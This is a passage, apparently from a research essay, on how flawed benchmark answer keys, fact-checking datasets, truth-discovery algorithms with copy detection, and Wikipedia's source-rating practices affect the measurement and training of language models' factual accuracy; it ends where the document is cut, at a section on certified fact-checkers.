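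FutureHouse, which builds AI research tools, examined the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam and found that published literature conflicted with about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Laboratories have only ever made a few atoms of oganesson, and chemists predict that it would be a solid.

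Phan and colleagues ran their own review and found that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of questions overall, and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. So the measured error rate of an answer key also depends on who reviews it and how many reviewers must object.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) audited the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143, and labelled the remaining 689 uncertain. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so not all 1,143 repaired questions had wrong answers. But most of the answers that did need repair were simply incorrect.

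Correcting an answer key can take a lot of judgement. One question concerns a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. It asks for the acceptance rate when both are the same model. The original answer was less than 1, because computer chips round the two calculations slightly differently. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, which is correct for the algorithm, but the original author seems to have been thinking about how it runs on real machines.

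Correcting the exam raised models' scores by about 8 to 11 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the items where the auditors had changed the question or answer. Experts made the final decisions, but the auditors used leading models to help find and repair errors, which may have biased the new answer key slightly towards the models' answers.

Hard tests may have so many wrong answer keys partly because of how people choose the questions. Contributors to *Humanity's Last Exam* had to submit questions that leading models failed. Suppose 3 of every 100 draft keys are wrong, and a model can answer 80% of the questions whose keys are right. If the writers keep only questions that the model appears to miss, they keep about 19 of the 97 with right keys and nearly all 3 with wrong keys, because even a correct answer counts as a miss when the key is wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 3%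 to about 13%. Cheng and colleagues also kept only questions that five models had failed, but their annotators checked the answers afterwards, which should have removed many errors.

Researchers can use the same effect to find wrong keys with little effort. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice question on which no more than one model's answer matched the key, and found two wrong keys among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high-school exam. This method misses any error that most of the models share with the key.

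Other audits don't check the facts. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of how misleading context affects models, assumed in its audit that the source facts were correct. Its annotators unanimously approved 149 of the 150 items they examined, which shows only that the researchers constructed the items as they intended.

### What a wrong key does to a score

Suppose a test has 100 yes-or-no questions and its answer key is wrong on 5 of them. A perfectly truthful model scores 95%, while a model that imitates the key scores 100%.

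The ranking of imperfect models can also come out backwards:

| Model | Truly correct answers | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|
| Always truthful | 100 | 95 |
| One mistake, on a question with a good key | 99 | 94 |
| Shares all five of the key's errors | 95 | 100 |

The third model makes five times as many mistakes as the second and scores six points higher.

An error in the answer key can raise a model's score only if the model makes the same mistake. If the key's errors are unrelated to the models' errors, they mostly lower every model's score. This seems to have happened with *Humanity's Last Exam*. By Zhai and colleagues' figures, no model overtook another after the exam was corrected. Shared mistakes are more likely when the model and the key draw on the same source. Wikipedia is a source for most of SimpleQA's key and a large part of models' training data, so an error there can easily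 end up in both.

Errors in the answer key also matter more as models improve. If about 3% of SimpleQA's keys are faulty, a truthful model should score around 97%. That hardly matters for a model that scores 55%, but Haas and colleagues report near-perfect scores on their cleaned version when models can search the web. At that level, the last few points may depend more on errors in the key than on how factual the models are.

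### Fact-checkers and volunteers

The tests described so far mostly avoid controversy, but Bashlovkina and colleagues deliberately included controversial claims. Their FactCheckQA contains 20,871 English claims reviewed by certified fact-checkers, such as the claim that scribbling on banknotes makes them invalid in India. The researchers used simple rules to sort the fact-checkers' written verdicts into three groups. For example, if a verdict contains "scam", the claim is labelled "false".

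Sixty percent of the claims were rated false and only 8% true, presumably because fact-checkers choose statements that people have reason to doubt. The other 32% had mixed or other verdicts, which cover half-truths, satire, statements that used to be true, and statements that mislead without being false. The main score excludes these 6,646 claims.

For the rest, the model sees the date and country of the fact-check and answers yes or no. A model that always said no would be right 88% of the time, so the researchers use balanced accuracy. This is the average of two shares: true claims that the model accepts and false claims that it rejects. Always saying no gives 0.5. They tested three sizes of Google's PaLM-2:

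| PaLM-2 model | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest (XXS) | 5% | 96% | 0.51 |
| Medium (S) | 67% | 77% | 0.72 |
| Large (L) | 83% | 77% | 0.80 |

The larger models did better because they accepted far more of the true claims. They were worse at rejecting false ones than the smallest model, which rejected almost everything. Adding search results to the prompt raised the medium model's score only from 0.72 to 0.74. The wording of the request mattered much more. When the researchers asked the model to explain why a claim was true, or to write an article about it, it went along with more than 80% of the false claims.

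These results are from 2023, and developers have long since replaced PaLM-2. A more recent test, *CommunityFact* (Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026), takes its correct answers from volunteers instead of professionals. It uses Community Notes, the corrections that users of the social network X write for misleading posts. A note becomes public only after contributors with differing viewpoints rate it helpful. GPT-5.5 turned posts and notes from 2025 into 15,992 claims about politics and finance in five languages, and labelled each claim true or false according to the note.

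The best model, Grok 4.3, scored 83.8 out of 100 with web search and 53.9 without search or extended reasoning. Like balanced accuracy, the measure gives true and false claims equal weight, but the calculation differs, so these scores aren't directly comparable with PaLM-2's.

Singh and colleagues also checked a sample of the claims independently and agreed with the key on 90.3% of them. In some mismatches, GPT-5.5 had made the claim sharper than the original post. In others, the claim depended on a contested legal or historical framing, such as the status of Kashmir, where the note's writer and the checker could both be reasonable. Labeling such claims only "true" or "false" means taking a side. Such claims are probably less common in the test than on X as a whole, because a note that divides its raters is unlikely to count as helpful and so won't be included.

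### The questions that tests leave out

Researchers can set aside a large share of questions. Haas and colleagues removed 12% of their remaining questions when they checked for conflicting sources. Zhai and colleagues labelled 28% of *Humanity's Last Exam* uncertain, and FactCheckQA's main score leaves out 32% of the claims. Some of these items are badly worded or partly true rather than contested, but contested claims are among the first to be excluded by any rule that requires a single indisputable answer.

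This limits what we can learn from the scores. Two models might both know the birthplaces of footballers and the boiling points of chemicals, but differ when asked whether fasting is good for people with diabetes. One describes the disagreement among sources, and the other states one side as settled fact. They would still get the same score on SimpleQA Verified, so a developer could make a model much more dogmatic about disputed matters without seeing any change in its score.

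Researchers can reasonably argue that they should delete disputed questions because they can't score them fairly. If History.com and Wikipedia disagree about when Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, an answer key with either date will penalise a model that relied on the other source, while deleting the question treats all models equally.

The defence of removing disputed questions holds under these tests' grading rules, which would reward guessing on such questions over giving a more informative answer. Suppose sources disagree on a date, and a model gives both dates and explains the disagreement. SimpleQA would mark this incorrect, because its rules reject any answer that contradicts the key, even with a hedge. SimpleQA Verified would mark it "not attempted", because the answer lists several candidates without settling on one. A model that picked one of the two dates at random would get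 the point half the time.

But researchers chose those rules and could choose others. TruthfulQA already accepts several correct answers to a question, and SimpleQA Verified accepts a range of numbers. An answer key for the Nixon question could list both dates and give full marks only to an answer that mentions the conflict between them.

Bashlovkina and colleagues also tried scoring the claims they had left out. They gave a judge model the title and explanation from the fact-checker's article and the tested model's answer, and asked whether the answer agreed with the fact-check. One claim was that 19.2 million people in the UK had declined a first COVID-19 vaccine. The fact-checker called this an overestimate, partly because it included many children who had never been offered one. When the researchers asked the tested model why so many people had declined, it listed reasons such as hesitancy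 and lack of access, and so accepted the inflated number.

The judge rated 58% of answers as agreeing with the fact-check when the model was prompted to think step by step about whether the claim was true, compared with 40% when it was prompted to explain the claim and 36% when it was prompted to write an article.

So at least some of these claims can be scored, and the results reveal a weakness that the main score leaves out. The measurement is noisier, though, because the judge was itself a PaLM-2 model, and on a similar task in the same study its verdicts were right 85% of the time. The experiment is also more informative about half-truths than about real disputes, because each claim still had one fact-checker's explanation as its reference source. On a question like the status of Kashmir, another competent fact-checker might have written a different explanation.

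Leaving disputed questions out of the main score makes a test fairer, but the questions are still worth keeping. Zhai and colleagues published their 689 uncertain questions as a separate set and labelled each with the reason for the uncertainty and the kind of expert who might resolve it. Other test makers could do the same with the questions they delete, attach the conflicting sources, and report separately how often a model's answers mention the conflict.

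## Can the reliability of sources be calculated from their disagreements?

The reliability of sources can be calculated from their disagreements if the sources make most of their mistakes independently and are right more often than not. In this method, called truth discovery, an algorithm uses only a record of which sources back which claims to estimate how reliable each source is and which claims are true. In principle, a developer could use it instead of choosing a reference source by hand. But the method treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, so its estimates can be badly wrong when sources copy one another or share a misconception.

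### How much should each source count?

Suppose we already know how accurate each source is, and we want to judge a yes-or-no claim that seems equally likely to be true or false. A source that judges a share *a* of such claims correctly will back this one with probability *a* if it is true and 1 − *a* if it is false. By Bayes' rule, its backing multiplies the odds that the claim is true by *a*/(1 − *a*).

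If the sources err independently, each further backer multiplies the odds again and each opponent divides them. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so we can treat the sources as voters, each with the weight

ln(*a*/(1 − *a*))

A source with accuracy 0.9 has a weight of 2.20, and one with accuracy 0.6 has a weight of 0.41. A source that guesses has a weight of zero. A source with accuracy below 0.5 has a negative weight, so its support counts against a claim.

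Suppose one source with accuracy 0.9 disagrees with several sources that each have accuracy 0.6. The lone source contributes odds of 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each of the others contributes 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

| Sources on the other side | Odds for the lone source | Chance that it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Three, independent | 9 to 3.375 | 0.73 |
| Six, independent | 9 to 11.39 | 0.44 |
| Six that copied one another | 9 to 1.5 | 0.86 |

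A majority vote would go against the lone source in all three cases. The right answer depends on the number of independent sources, and six copies of the same source count as one.

A source's weight also depends on how many wrong answers are possible. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009), a paper on merging web data, gives the more general weight ln(*na*/(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the source's accuracy and *n* is the number of possible wrong answers, all equally likely. With ten possible wrong answers, the lone source's chance of being right when the three others agree against it falls from 0.73 to 0.03, because three independent sources would rarely pick the same wrong answer out of ten.

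Mistakes are often not spread so evenly. Questions in TruthfulQA, for example, have a popular wrong answer that is a common misconception. If everyone who errs gives that answer, the question effectively has two possible answers, and the lone source's chance is back to 0.73. So the same four sources can support opposite conclusions, depending on whether those who err tend to give the same wrong answer.

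### Working out accuracy without an answer key

We usually don't know how accurate sources are, but if three independent sources answer yes-or-no questions, we can calculate each one's accuracy from how often each pair agrees. Two sources agree when both are right or both are wrong. For a source with accuracy *a*, let *b* = 2*a* − 1, which is 0 if the source guesses and 1 if it is perfect. Then doubling a pair's agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives the product of their *b* values.

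Suppose sources A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 56%. The products of their *b* values are then 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives the square of A's *b*, which is 0.64. So A's *b* is 0.8, and its accuracy is 0.9. The same steps give accuracies of 0.8 for B and 0.6 for C, without anyone looking up the answers.

However, *b* could also be −0.8, which has the same square. Sources with accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would agree with each other exactly as often as these three do. We have to assume that the sources are better than chance on average, because we can't infer this from their disagreements.

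With many sources and gaps in the data, researchers estimate the accuracies by repetition. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the general procedure:

1. Give every source the same trust.
2. Score each claim by the trust of the sources that back it, and provisionally accept the best-scoring answer to each question.
3. Rescore each source by how well its claims did.
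4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

The survey illustrates this with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Abraham Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Mahatma Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| John Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
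| Barack Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Franklin Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

We can run the procedure by hand with the log-odds weights. In the first round every source counts equally, so the majority decides every question except Gandhi's, where there is a three-way tie. If the program happens to pick Porbandar, the right answer, then Source 2 has five of its six answers accepted, Source 3 has four and Source 1 has two, so their weights are 1.61, 0.69 and −0.69. In the second round, Kenya scores 0.69 − 0.69 = 0 and Hawaii scores 1.61. Source 2's answer therefore replaces the one that Sources 1 and 3 gave, and all six answers are now correct, as in the survey.

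But if the program breaks the tie in favour of Mumbai, Source 3 gets the highest weight. In the second round, the program then selects Kenya as Obama's birthplace and Maryland as Washington's. In this table, Sources 2 and 3 each agree with Source 1 against the other exactly once. Nothing in the data favours the better source, so the result depends on how the program breaks the tie.

Chance would rarely matter this much in a table with thousands of claims, but Li and colleagues warn that different ways of breaking ties can lead to quite different weights. They also point out that starting with equal trust in every source makes the results rely on the majority, which is a problem when most sources are poor. In one task they cite, where 18 systems extracted facts from text, 62% of the true answers each came from only one or two systems. Some researchers therefore start the procedure with a few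 known answers or with a source they already trust.

The sources also need to answer many of the same questions. An algorithm has almost no evidence for judging a website that makes only two claims, and none for a website whose claims appear nowhere else.

### From doctors to film casts

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene estimated doctors' error rates from their differing assessments of the same patients. Their method alternates between estimating the probability of each answer and estimating each doctor's error rates.

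*Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web* (Yin, Han and Yu, 2008) addresses this problem for websites with an algorithm called TruthFinder. In its basic form, TruthFinder scores a claim by the probability that at least one source supporting it is right. Three sources with accuracy 0.6 give their claim a score of 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94, while a source with accuracy 0.9 gives the opposite claim a score of 0.90. Because the claims contradict each other, they can't both be this probable. Dong and colleagues explain that the formula ignores sources supporting other answers, so TruthFinder needs an extra factor to reduce its overconfidence.

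Many questions, such as who acted in a film, have several right answers. *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration* (Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2012) handles these by giving each source two scores. Sensitivity is the share of true claims that the source includes, and specificity is the share of false claims that it leaves out. In the paper's example, Netflix lists only one of three Harry Potter actors but no wrong ones, while an invented site called BadSource.com lists two of the three and adds Johnny Depp. Both sites are 50% accurate, but a name that appears only on Netflix is much more credible than one that appears only on BadSource.com. The paper's latent truth model estimates both scores for every source while also estimating which claims are true.

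This also gives a way to decide how much an omission should count. Suppose an encyclopedia lists 95% of a film's real cast and a fan page lists 30%, and each includes 1% of the false names found on other sites. If the encyclopedia omits a name, the odds that the person was in the film fall by a factor of about 20, compared with only 1.4 if the fan page omits it. FActScore penalises a claim missing from a Wikipedia article equally whether the article is thorough or three sentences long.

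### When sources copy each other

The three-source calculation fails when one source copies another. Suppose B and C always give identical answers and are 60% accurate, while A is independent and 90% accurate. A agrees with each of them on 58% of questions, and they agree with each other on 100%. The formula then gives an accuracy of 100% for B and C and 58% for A.

Dong and colleagues detect copying from shared mistakes. Two good sources will often give the same right answer, since there is only one, but they will seldom make the same unusual mistake independently. The odds that two sources are dependent are

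*α*/(1 − *α*) × [(1 − *ε* + *cε*)/(1 − *ε*)]^*t* × [(*cn* + *ε* − *cε*)/*ε*]^*f* × (1 − *c*)^*d*

Here *t* is the number of true answers the two sources share, *f* is the number of false answers they share, and *d* is the number of questions on which they differ. *α* is the initial probability that they are dependent, *ε* is the error rate, *c* is the share of a copier's answers that are copied, and *n* is again the number of possible wrong answers.

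With the settings that the researchers used for data from online bookshops (*α* = 0.2, *ε* = 0.2, *c* = 0.8, *n* = 100), each shared true answer multiplies the odds of dependence by 1.2, each shared false answer multiplies them by 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5. Shared false answers are much weaker evidence of dependence when fewer wrong answers are possible. With two possible wrong answers instead of 100, each shared false answer multiplies the odds by only about 8.

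The algorithm then reduces a likely copier's vote instead of discarding it, since copiers may add some information of their own. If three sources back a claim, each pair has a 40% chance of being dependent, and *c* is 0.8, their votes count as 1, 0.68 and 0.46.

The algorithm uses shared mistakes to detect copying, but it has to account for copying to identify the mistakes. Dong and colleagues therefore check for copying from the first round, before copied answers can decide the vote, and in each round they update their estimates of which sources copy and which answers are correct.

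They tested the method on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about the authors. For 100 of the books, they compared the results with the names on the covers:

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Estimating accuracy but ignoring copying | 79% |
| Detecting copying but treating all shops as equally accurate | 83% |
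| Both | 87% |
| Both, and treating similar lists as partial support | 89% |

Of the 2,916 pairs of shops with at least ten books in common, 508 seemed to be dependent. The ten most-copied shops were large, but a majority vote among them got only 58% of the author lists right, so how often a shop was copied was evidently a poor guide to its accuracy.

These results come from one kind of data and a small answer key. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) shows with synthetic data that sparse answer keys can bias comparisons between truth-discovery methods, so the exact order of the table may not hold elsewhere. But the gain from majority vote to the full method is large. On the 143 books for which majority vote and the method that did both gave different authors, the latter was correct for 119 and majority vote for 15.

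Dong and colleagues also simulated deliberate falsification, in which a group of sources tried to overturn true answers that 25 others supported. When the group copied one poor source, even 1,000 sources couldn't change an answer. But four could change one if their leader was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of its answers. Changing five answers at once took more than 700. An attacker therefore does best by publishing accurate material and lying rarely, and copy detection offers little protection against that.

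Copied errors are common in news. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues) mentions a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt for a second time. In cases like these, a reader who checks several sites may find that they copied the same mistake.

The Pravda network does this on purpose and on a large scale. Its roughly 150 websites republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators while appearing to be separate outlets. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories the network had spread. It reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the stories in about a third of their answers, and argued that the network was flooding the web to influence AI models.

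Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues dispute this interpretation in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). In their test of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites. They think the chatbots mostly cited these sites when better sources had published little on the subject, and not because the network had manipulated the models. The two tests used different questions, and NewsGuard's included leading ones, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

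Copy detection should help truth discovery a great deal if the problem is the number of copies, because it would reduce 150 sites to roughly one vote. It won't help much if the problem is a lack of other coverage, since a single vote is enough to decide a claim that no other source addresses.

### Accuracy on easy facts

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google, 2015) applied truth discovery to a large part of the web. Sixteen programs extracted 2.8 billion statements, such as ones about Barack Obama's nationality, from more than two billion pages. By default, each source starts with an accuracy of 0.8. The algorithm uses these accuracies to calculate how likely each statement is to be true. It then sets each source's accuracy to the average probability of its statements, and repeats both steps.

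Earlier work had found that the programs misread pages far more often than the pages were wrong, so the researchers estimated the two kinds of error separately. In their example, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Counting every program's reading of every page produces a tie, with 12 readings for each nationality. A factuality verifier that extracts claims from web pages can likewise count its own misreading as a source's error.

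The method scored 5.6 million websites. The researchers examined 100 sites with scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. PageRank is Google's measure of a page's importance, based on links to it. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by the new score. The new score therefore found good sites that few people linked to, which is useful if search rankings otherwise determine which pages a verifier reads.

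Twelve of the 100 sites had high scores mainly because they stated trivial facts correctly. A site about Hindi films, for example, can be right thousands of times by giving each film's language as Hindi, but that is little reason to trust its account of a director's tax dispute.

Li and colleagues note that most truth-discovery methods assume a source is equally likely to be right about everything. Suppose a site makes 900 easy yes-or-no claims, of which 99% are true, and 100 on disputed matters, of which 50% are true, no better than chance. Its overall accuracy is 94%, so a method that makes this assumption multiplies the odds of any claim the site backs by about 16, even on disputed matters, where the site's backing should leave the odds unchanged.

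An algorithm can estimate a source's accuracy separately for each subject, and Li and colleagues describe several such algorithms. This works for film casts and flight times, where sources mostly agree and the exceptions are informative. It works less well for contested claims, because the algorithm must determine which side is right before it can score the sources, and it does so by counting the sources on each side.

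Most methods also assume that each question has exactly one true answer. The British and New Zealand food agencies give different limits for keeping cooked rice. Such a method would accept one figure and then lower its reliability estimate for the other agency, although neither has obviously made a mistake. Li and colleagues mention a method that lets the truth depend on the user. That seems more suitable for a reader in Auckland, but it needs information about the user's prior knowledge and preferences.

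The most accurate version of the Google system also relied on a chosen reference source. The researchers replaced its default starting accuracies with ones based on Freebase, a public database of facts, which cut the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied more than half of the test labels, so part of the improvement may only be closer agreement with Freebase. The researchers had no copy detection that could handle billions of pages, which left the system exposed to copied errors, the most damaging kind.

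### Language models as judges and as sources

Language models can now compare conflicting records directly. In *Single and Multi Truth Data Fusion using Large Language Models*, Kucuk, Paton and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of the values that different sources reported and asked for the correct value or values. They tested books and films, which can have several authors or directors, and flights, which have one correct value for details such as departure time or gate. The scores below are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of chosen values that are correct) and recall (the share of correct values that the method finds).

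| Method | Books | Films | Flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Latent truth model | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini, best prompt | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Although GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, it beat the older algorithms on all three sets. Some of its advantage probably comes from reading formats better, since the older methods compare text literally and may treat two ways of writing the same departure time as a conflict. The model may also have known some of the answers already. When Kucuk and colleagues hid the flight numbers and routes, its best score fell only from 0.912 to 0.905, but they didn't run a similar test for books or films, where memory could help more.

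Results also varied a lot with the prompt and the model. On books, the model's score fell to between 0.38 and 0.53 when the prompt used general words like "entity" and "source" instead of "book" and "seller". A larger model, Claude Sonnet, did best on books but scored only 0.34 on flights. The best prompts in the table are the ones that scored best on the test itself, which slightly inflates the model's results, and its lead on films is small enough for this to matter.

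Unlike truth discovery, this approach shows the model one book, film or flight at a time, so the model can't learn from 1,000 other books that a particular seller is careless. It can only use the values in the prompt and whatever it already associates with the sources' names.

Language models can also be the sources that disagree. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) applied truth discovery to 13 AI agents' answers to multiple-choice questions. The agents used only five families of base model. Six were versions of Llama 3.2 with different instructions or methods, and they scored 43% to 49% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Four used Qwen2.5 and scored 76% to 83%.

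The Dawid–Skene method scored 50%, compared with 62% for a simple majority vote. It gave the same answer as the Llama group on 98.8% of questions because the six similar agents agreed with one another, so the method rated them as highly reliable. It ranked the agents in roughly the reverse order of their true accuracy. On simulated agents that erred independently, the same code scored 99.2%, compared with 97.8% for majority vote, so the failure came from the shared errors rather than a bug in the code.

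Berti-Equille corrects for this by dividing each agent's vote by the number of agents in its group, so that six Llama agents count as about one. This raised accuracy to 72% without labelled answers. On a larger set of 10,000 questions, the gain was smaller, from 67.4% to 70.7%. The method works about as well when it infers the groups from how often agents give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right.

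Dong and colleagues' method of looking for shared mistakes worked much worse here. Berti-Equille added simulated agents that all gave the same wrong answers. Once these agents were the majority, the algorithm treated their answers as true, so it found no shared mistakes and didn't discount the agents.

Discounting groups can reduce accuracy when the largest group is also the best. Berti-Equille tested many smaller random combinations of the agents on MMLU. Discounting the largest group beat majority vote in 98% of the combinations where that group was weaker than the rest, but did worse than majority vote in 84% of those where it was the most accurate. Berti-Equille tried two statistics for distinguishing these situations without labelled answers, and neither was reliable. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, no method of combining the agents significantly beat majority vote.

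All the agents were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about current leading models. Shared errors may well be a bigger problem for those models, since Berti-Equille cites evidence that more capable models make correlated errors even when their designs differ.

### Using the estimates as a reward

None of the factuality rewards described so far uses truth discovery, and neither Kucuk and colleagues nor Berti-Equille trained a model on its results. The closest method is probably that of Tian and colleagues, which asks one model the same question 20 times and rewards the answers it gives most consistently. In truth-discovery terms, those 20 answers are votes from near-copies of a single source.

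A developer who used truth discovery would replace the verifier's yes or no with a probability. In the first example, an answer that agrees with the lone source would get a reward of 0.73, and one that agrees with the three weaker sources would get 0.27. This seems fairer than treating whichever page Google ranks first as correct, and a well-supported minority view could get a higher reward than a popular mistake.

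But the usual training algorithm would discard the uncertainty. Suppose two of the model's eight answers agree with the lone source and six agree with the others. Group relative policy optimisation divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the two answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the six get −0.58, exactly as if the rewards were 1 and 0. The model would learn the lone source's answer as firmly as if that answer were certain, despite a 27% chance that it is wrong. To avoid this, the developer could leave out the division, or reward the model for stating a probability close to 0.73.

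The reward would also change as people published new pages. That helps when the pages report new evidence, but it also gives anyone who wants to influence a model a reason to build up trusted sites and then use them sparingly, as in Dong and colleagues' simulation. Pages written by language models are another risk, because they may share the same errors even when they appear on thousands of unrelated sites. If those errors include ones made by the model being trained, truth discovery would count the model's own mistakes as independent support for them.

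A small number of checked answers may help more than a better algorithm. Picking the agent that did best on 20 labelled MMLU questions gave 80.5% accuracy, compared with 71.1% for Berti-Equille's method without labels. A developer could similarly have experts check a few dozen claims from each source in each subject, then rely on the sources that do best. This would probably work well for drug doses and election results. For contested claims, the experts would disagree too, and the developer would have to choose which of them to believe.

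## How do encyclopedia editors and fact-checkers decide what may be stated as fact?

Wikipedia's editors state a claim as fact when reliable published sources support it and don't seriously disagree about it. When sources disagree, the editors report who holds which view. They judge a source by its reputation for checking facts and argue about hard cases in public. Professional fact-checkers investigate claims themselves, and an outside body certifies the way they work. Researchers use the output of both groups to train and test language models, but they often leave out the original attributions and caveats.

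### From a published source to a sentence

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that a reliable source has already published a claim before an editor adds it to an article, even if the editor is sure it is true. An editor who wants to add that cooked rice keeps for two days, for example, must show that such a source exists, usually with a footnote to a page that directly supports the claim. Footnotes are mandatory for quotations, contentious statements about living people, and anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge. Other editors may delete a sentence that lacks a required footnote. If the sentence has a footnote, an editor who wants to delete it must name a specific problem with the sentence.

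New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries allows two days, and its page would satisfy this rule. But the British Food Standards Agency advises 24 hours, so the editor can't state two days as fact. The policy calls for in-text attribution, which means naming each source in the sentence that gives its advice.

Editors give each view due weight, meaning space in rough proportion to its prominence in reliable sources. They must include significant minority views but may leave out views held by tiny minorities, except in articles about those views. They may use biased sources, as long as they summarise them neutrally.

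The editor also may not settle the conflict by combining a paper on bacterial growth with a survey of fridge temperatures to conclude that the real limit is 36 hours. Wikipedia calls this original research and forbids it, even if the reasoning is sound. Volunteers often can't check a stranger's reasoning about microbiology, though they can check whether a footnote supports a sentence.

Wikipedia requires stronger sourcing for some claims than for others. Editors need several high-quality sources for a claim that contradicts the prevailing view in its field, or for an important claim that the mainstream press hasn't covered. For medical claims, they should prefer researchers to journalists and should not treat a newspaper as a reliable source. They must immediately delete contentious material about living people if it is unsourced or poorly sourced, but they can leave a dubious sentence about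 a bridge in place with a "citation needed" tag.

For years, the policy summed this up as "verifiability, not truth". The rest of the sentence, given in The Wikipedian's blog post *Verifiability and Truth*, explained that the test was whether readers could check that a reliable source had published the material, not whether editors thought unsourced material was true. The phrase was meant to stop people adding things merely because they believed them, but some editors read it as permission to keep sourced statements they knew to be false. In Wikipedia's *verifiability rfc*, an October 2011 discussion of new wording, one supporter of the change complained that others were misreading the phrase, and another called it idiotic. *Verifiable but not false*, an essay by Wikipedia editors, says that the encyclopedia does care about truth. By 2024 the phrase had moved to a footnote of the policy.

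In factuality training, a verifier that rewards any claim with a supporting page applies "verifiability, not truth" in the sense that Wikipedia's editors rejected. Wikipedia's policy says that not everything verifiable belongs in an article, so an editor who knows that a source is wrong can leave its claim out. The verifiers described so far have no equivalent step.

### How editors rate sources

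Editors kept having the same arguments about the same newspapers and websites, so in 2018 they began to collect the outcomes in Wikipedia's perennial sources list. It has five categories:

| Category | What editors may do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Cite the source within its areas of expertise | BBC, Associated Press |
| No consensus, unclear, or additional considerations apply | Decide case by case | China Daily, BuzzFeed |
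| Generally unreliable | Normally avoid it, and never use it for information about a living person | The Federalist, The Canary |
| Deprecated | Avoid it, except for uncontroversial statements about itself | The Gateway Pundit, Global Times |
| Blacklisted | Nothing without special permission, because the software blocks links to it | Breitbart News, InfoWars |

Blacklisting is mainly a defence against spam, so the table doesn't simply rank sources from best to worst. Few sources are in the two strictest categories. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) counted 356 sources on the list in September 2021, of which 36 were deprecated and 18 blacklisted.

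The list covers only sources that editors have repeatedly questioned. It may omit excellent journals that nobody has doubted, as well as sites so bad that nobody has tried to cite them. A developer who accepted only the "generally reliable" entries would therefore exclude much of the best published work.

Many entries also divide a source by subject or period. The technology site CNET has three entries in the June 2025 version of the list. Editors consider its technology coverage generally reliable up to October 2020, when the marketing company Red Ventures bought the site. They have no consensus on the next two years, because executives pressed staff to write more favourably about advertisers. They consider CNET generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began using an AI tool that wrote more than 70 articles on personal finance, over half of which later needed corrections. According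 to the list, CNET changed hands again in August 2024, so the reasons for distrusting it may no longer apply.

Fox News also has three entries, divided by subject. In the May 2024 version, editors rated it generally unreliable for politics, especially from November 2020, and rated its reliability on science as unclear. On other subjects they had historically considered it generally reliable, but a 2023 discussion ended without formal agreement. Editors could cite its talk shows for attributed opinions but not for facts. *Discussion report* (2022), in The Signpost, a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, describes one debate about Fox that ran to 637,011 bytes, roughly the length of a novel, and ended with the community divided.

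Other raters can disagree with Wikipedia's editors. In July 2022 NewsGuard gave a red rating to the websites of both Fox News and its liberal rival MSNBC, citing the practices of their television channels. Wikipedia's editors rate MSNBC, now called MS NOW, as generally reliable.

A source's rating can change quickly. In May 2024, editors had a single entry for the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, and rated it generally reliable. A month later, after a long discussion, they split the entry by subject. The June 2025 list still rates the ADL generally reliable on most subjects, including American hate groups. Editors decide case by case whether to rely on it for antisemitism unconnected with Israel or Zionism. They rate it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict because they judged that it acts as a pro-Israeli advocacy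 group and has left false statements uncorrected. The ADL and dozens of Jewish organisations objected.

A developer who used a May 2024 copy of the list to score answers about the conflict would have counted the ADL's statements as good evidence, but a developer who used a July copy would have counted the same statements as poor evidence.

### Certified fact-checkers

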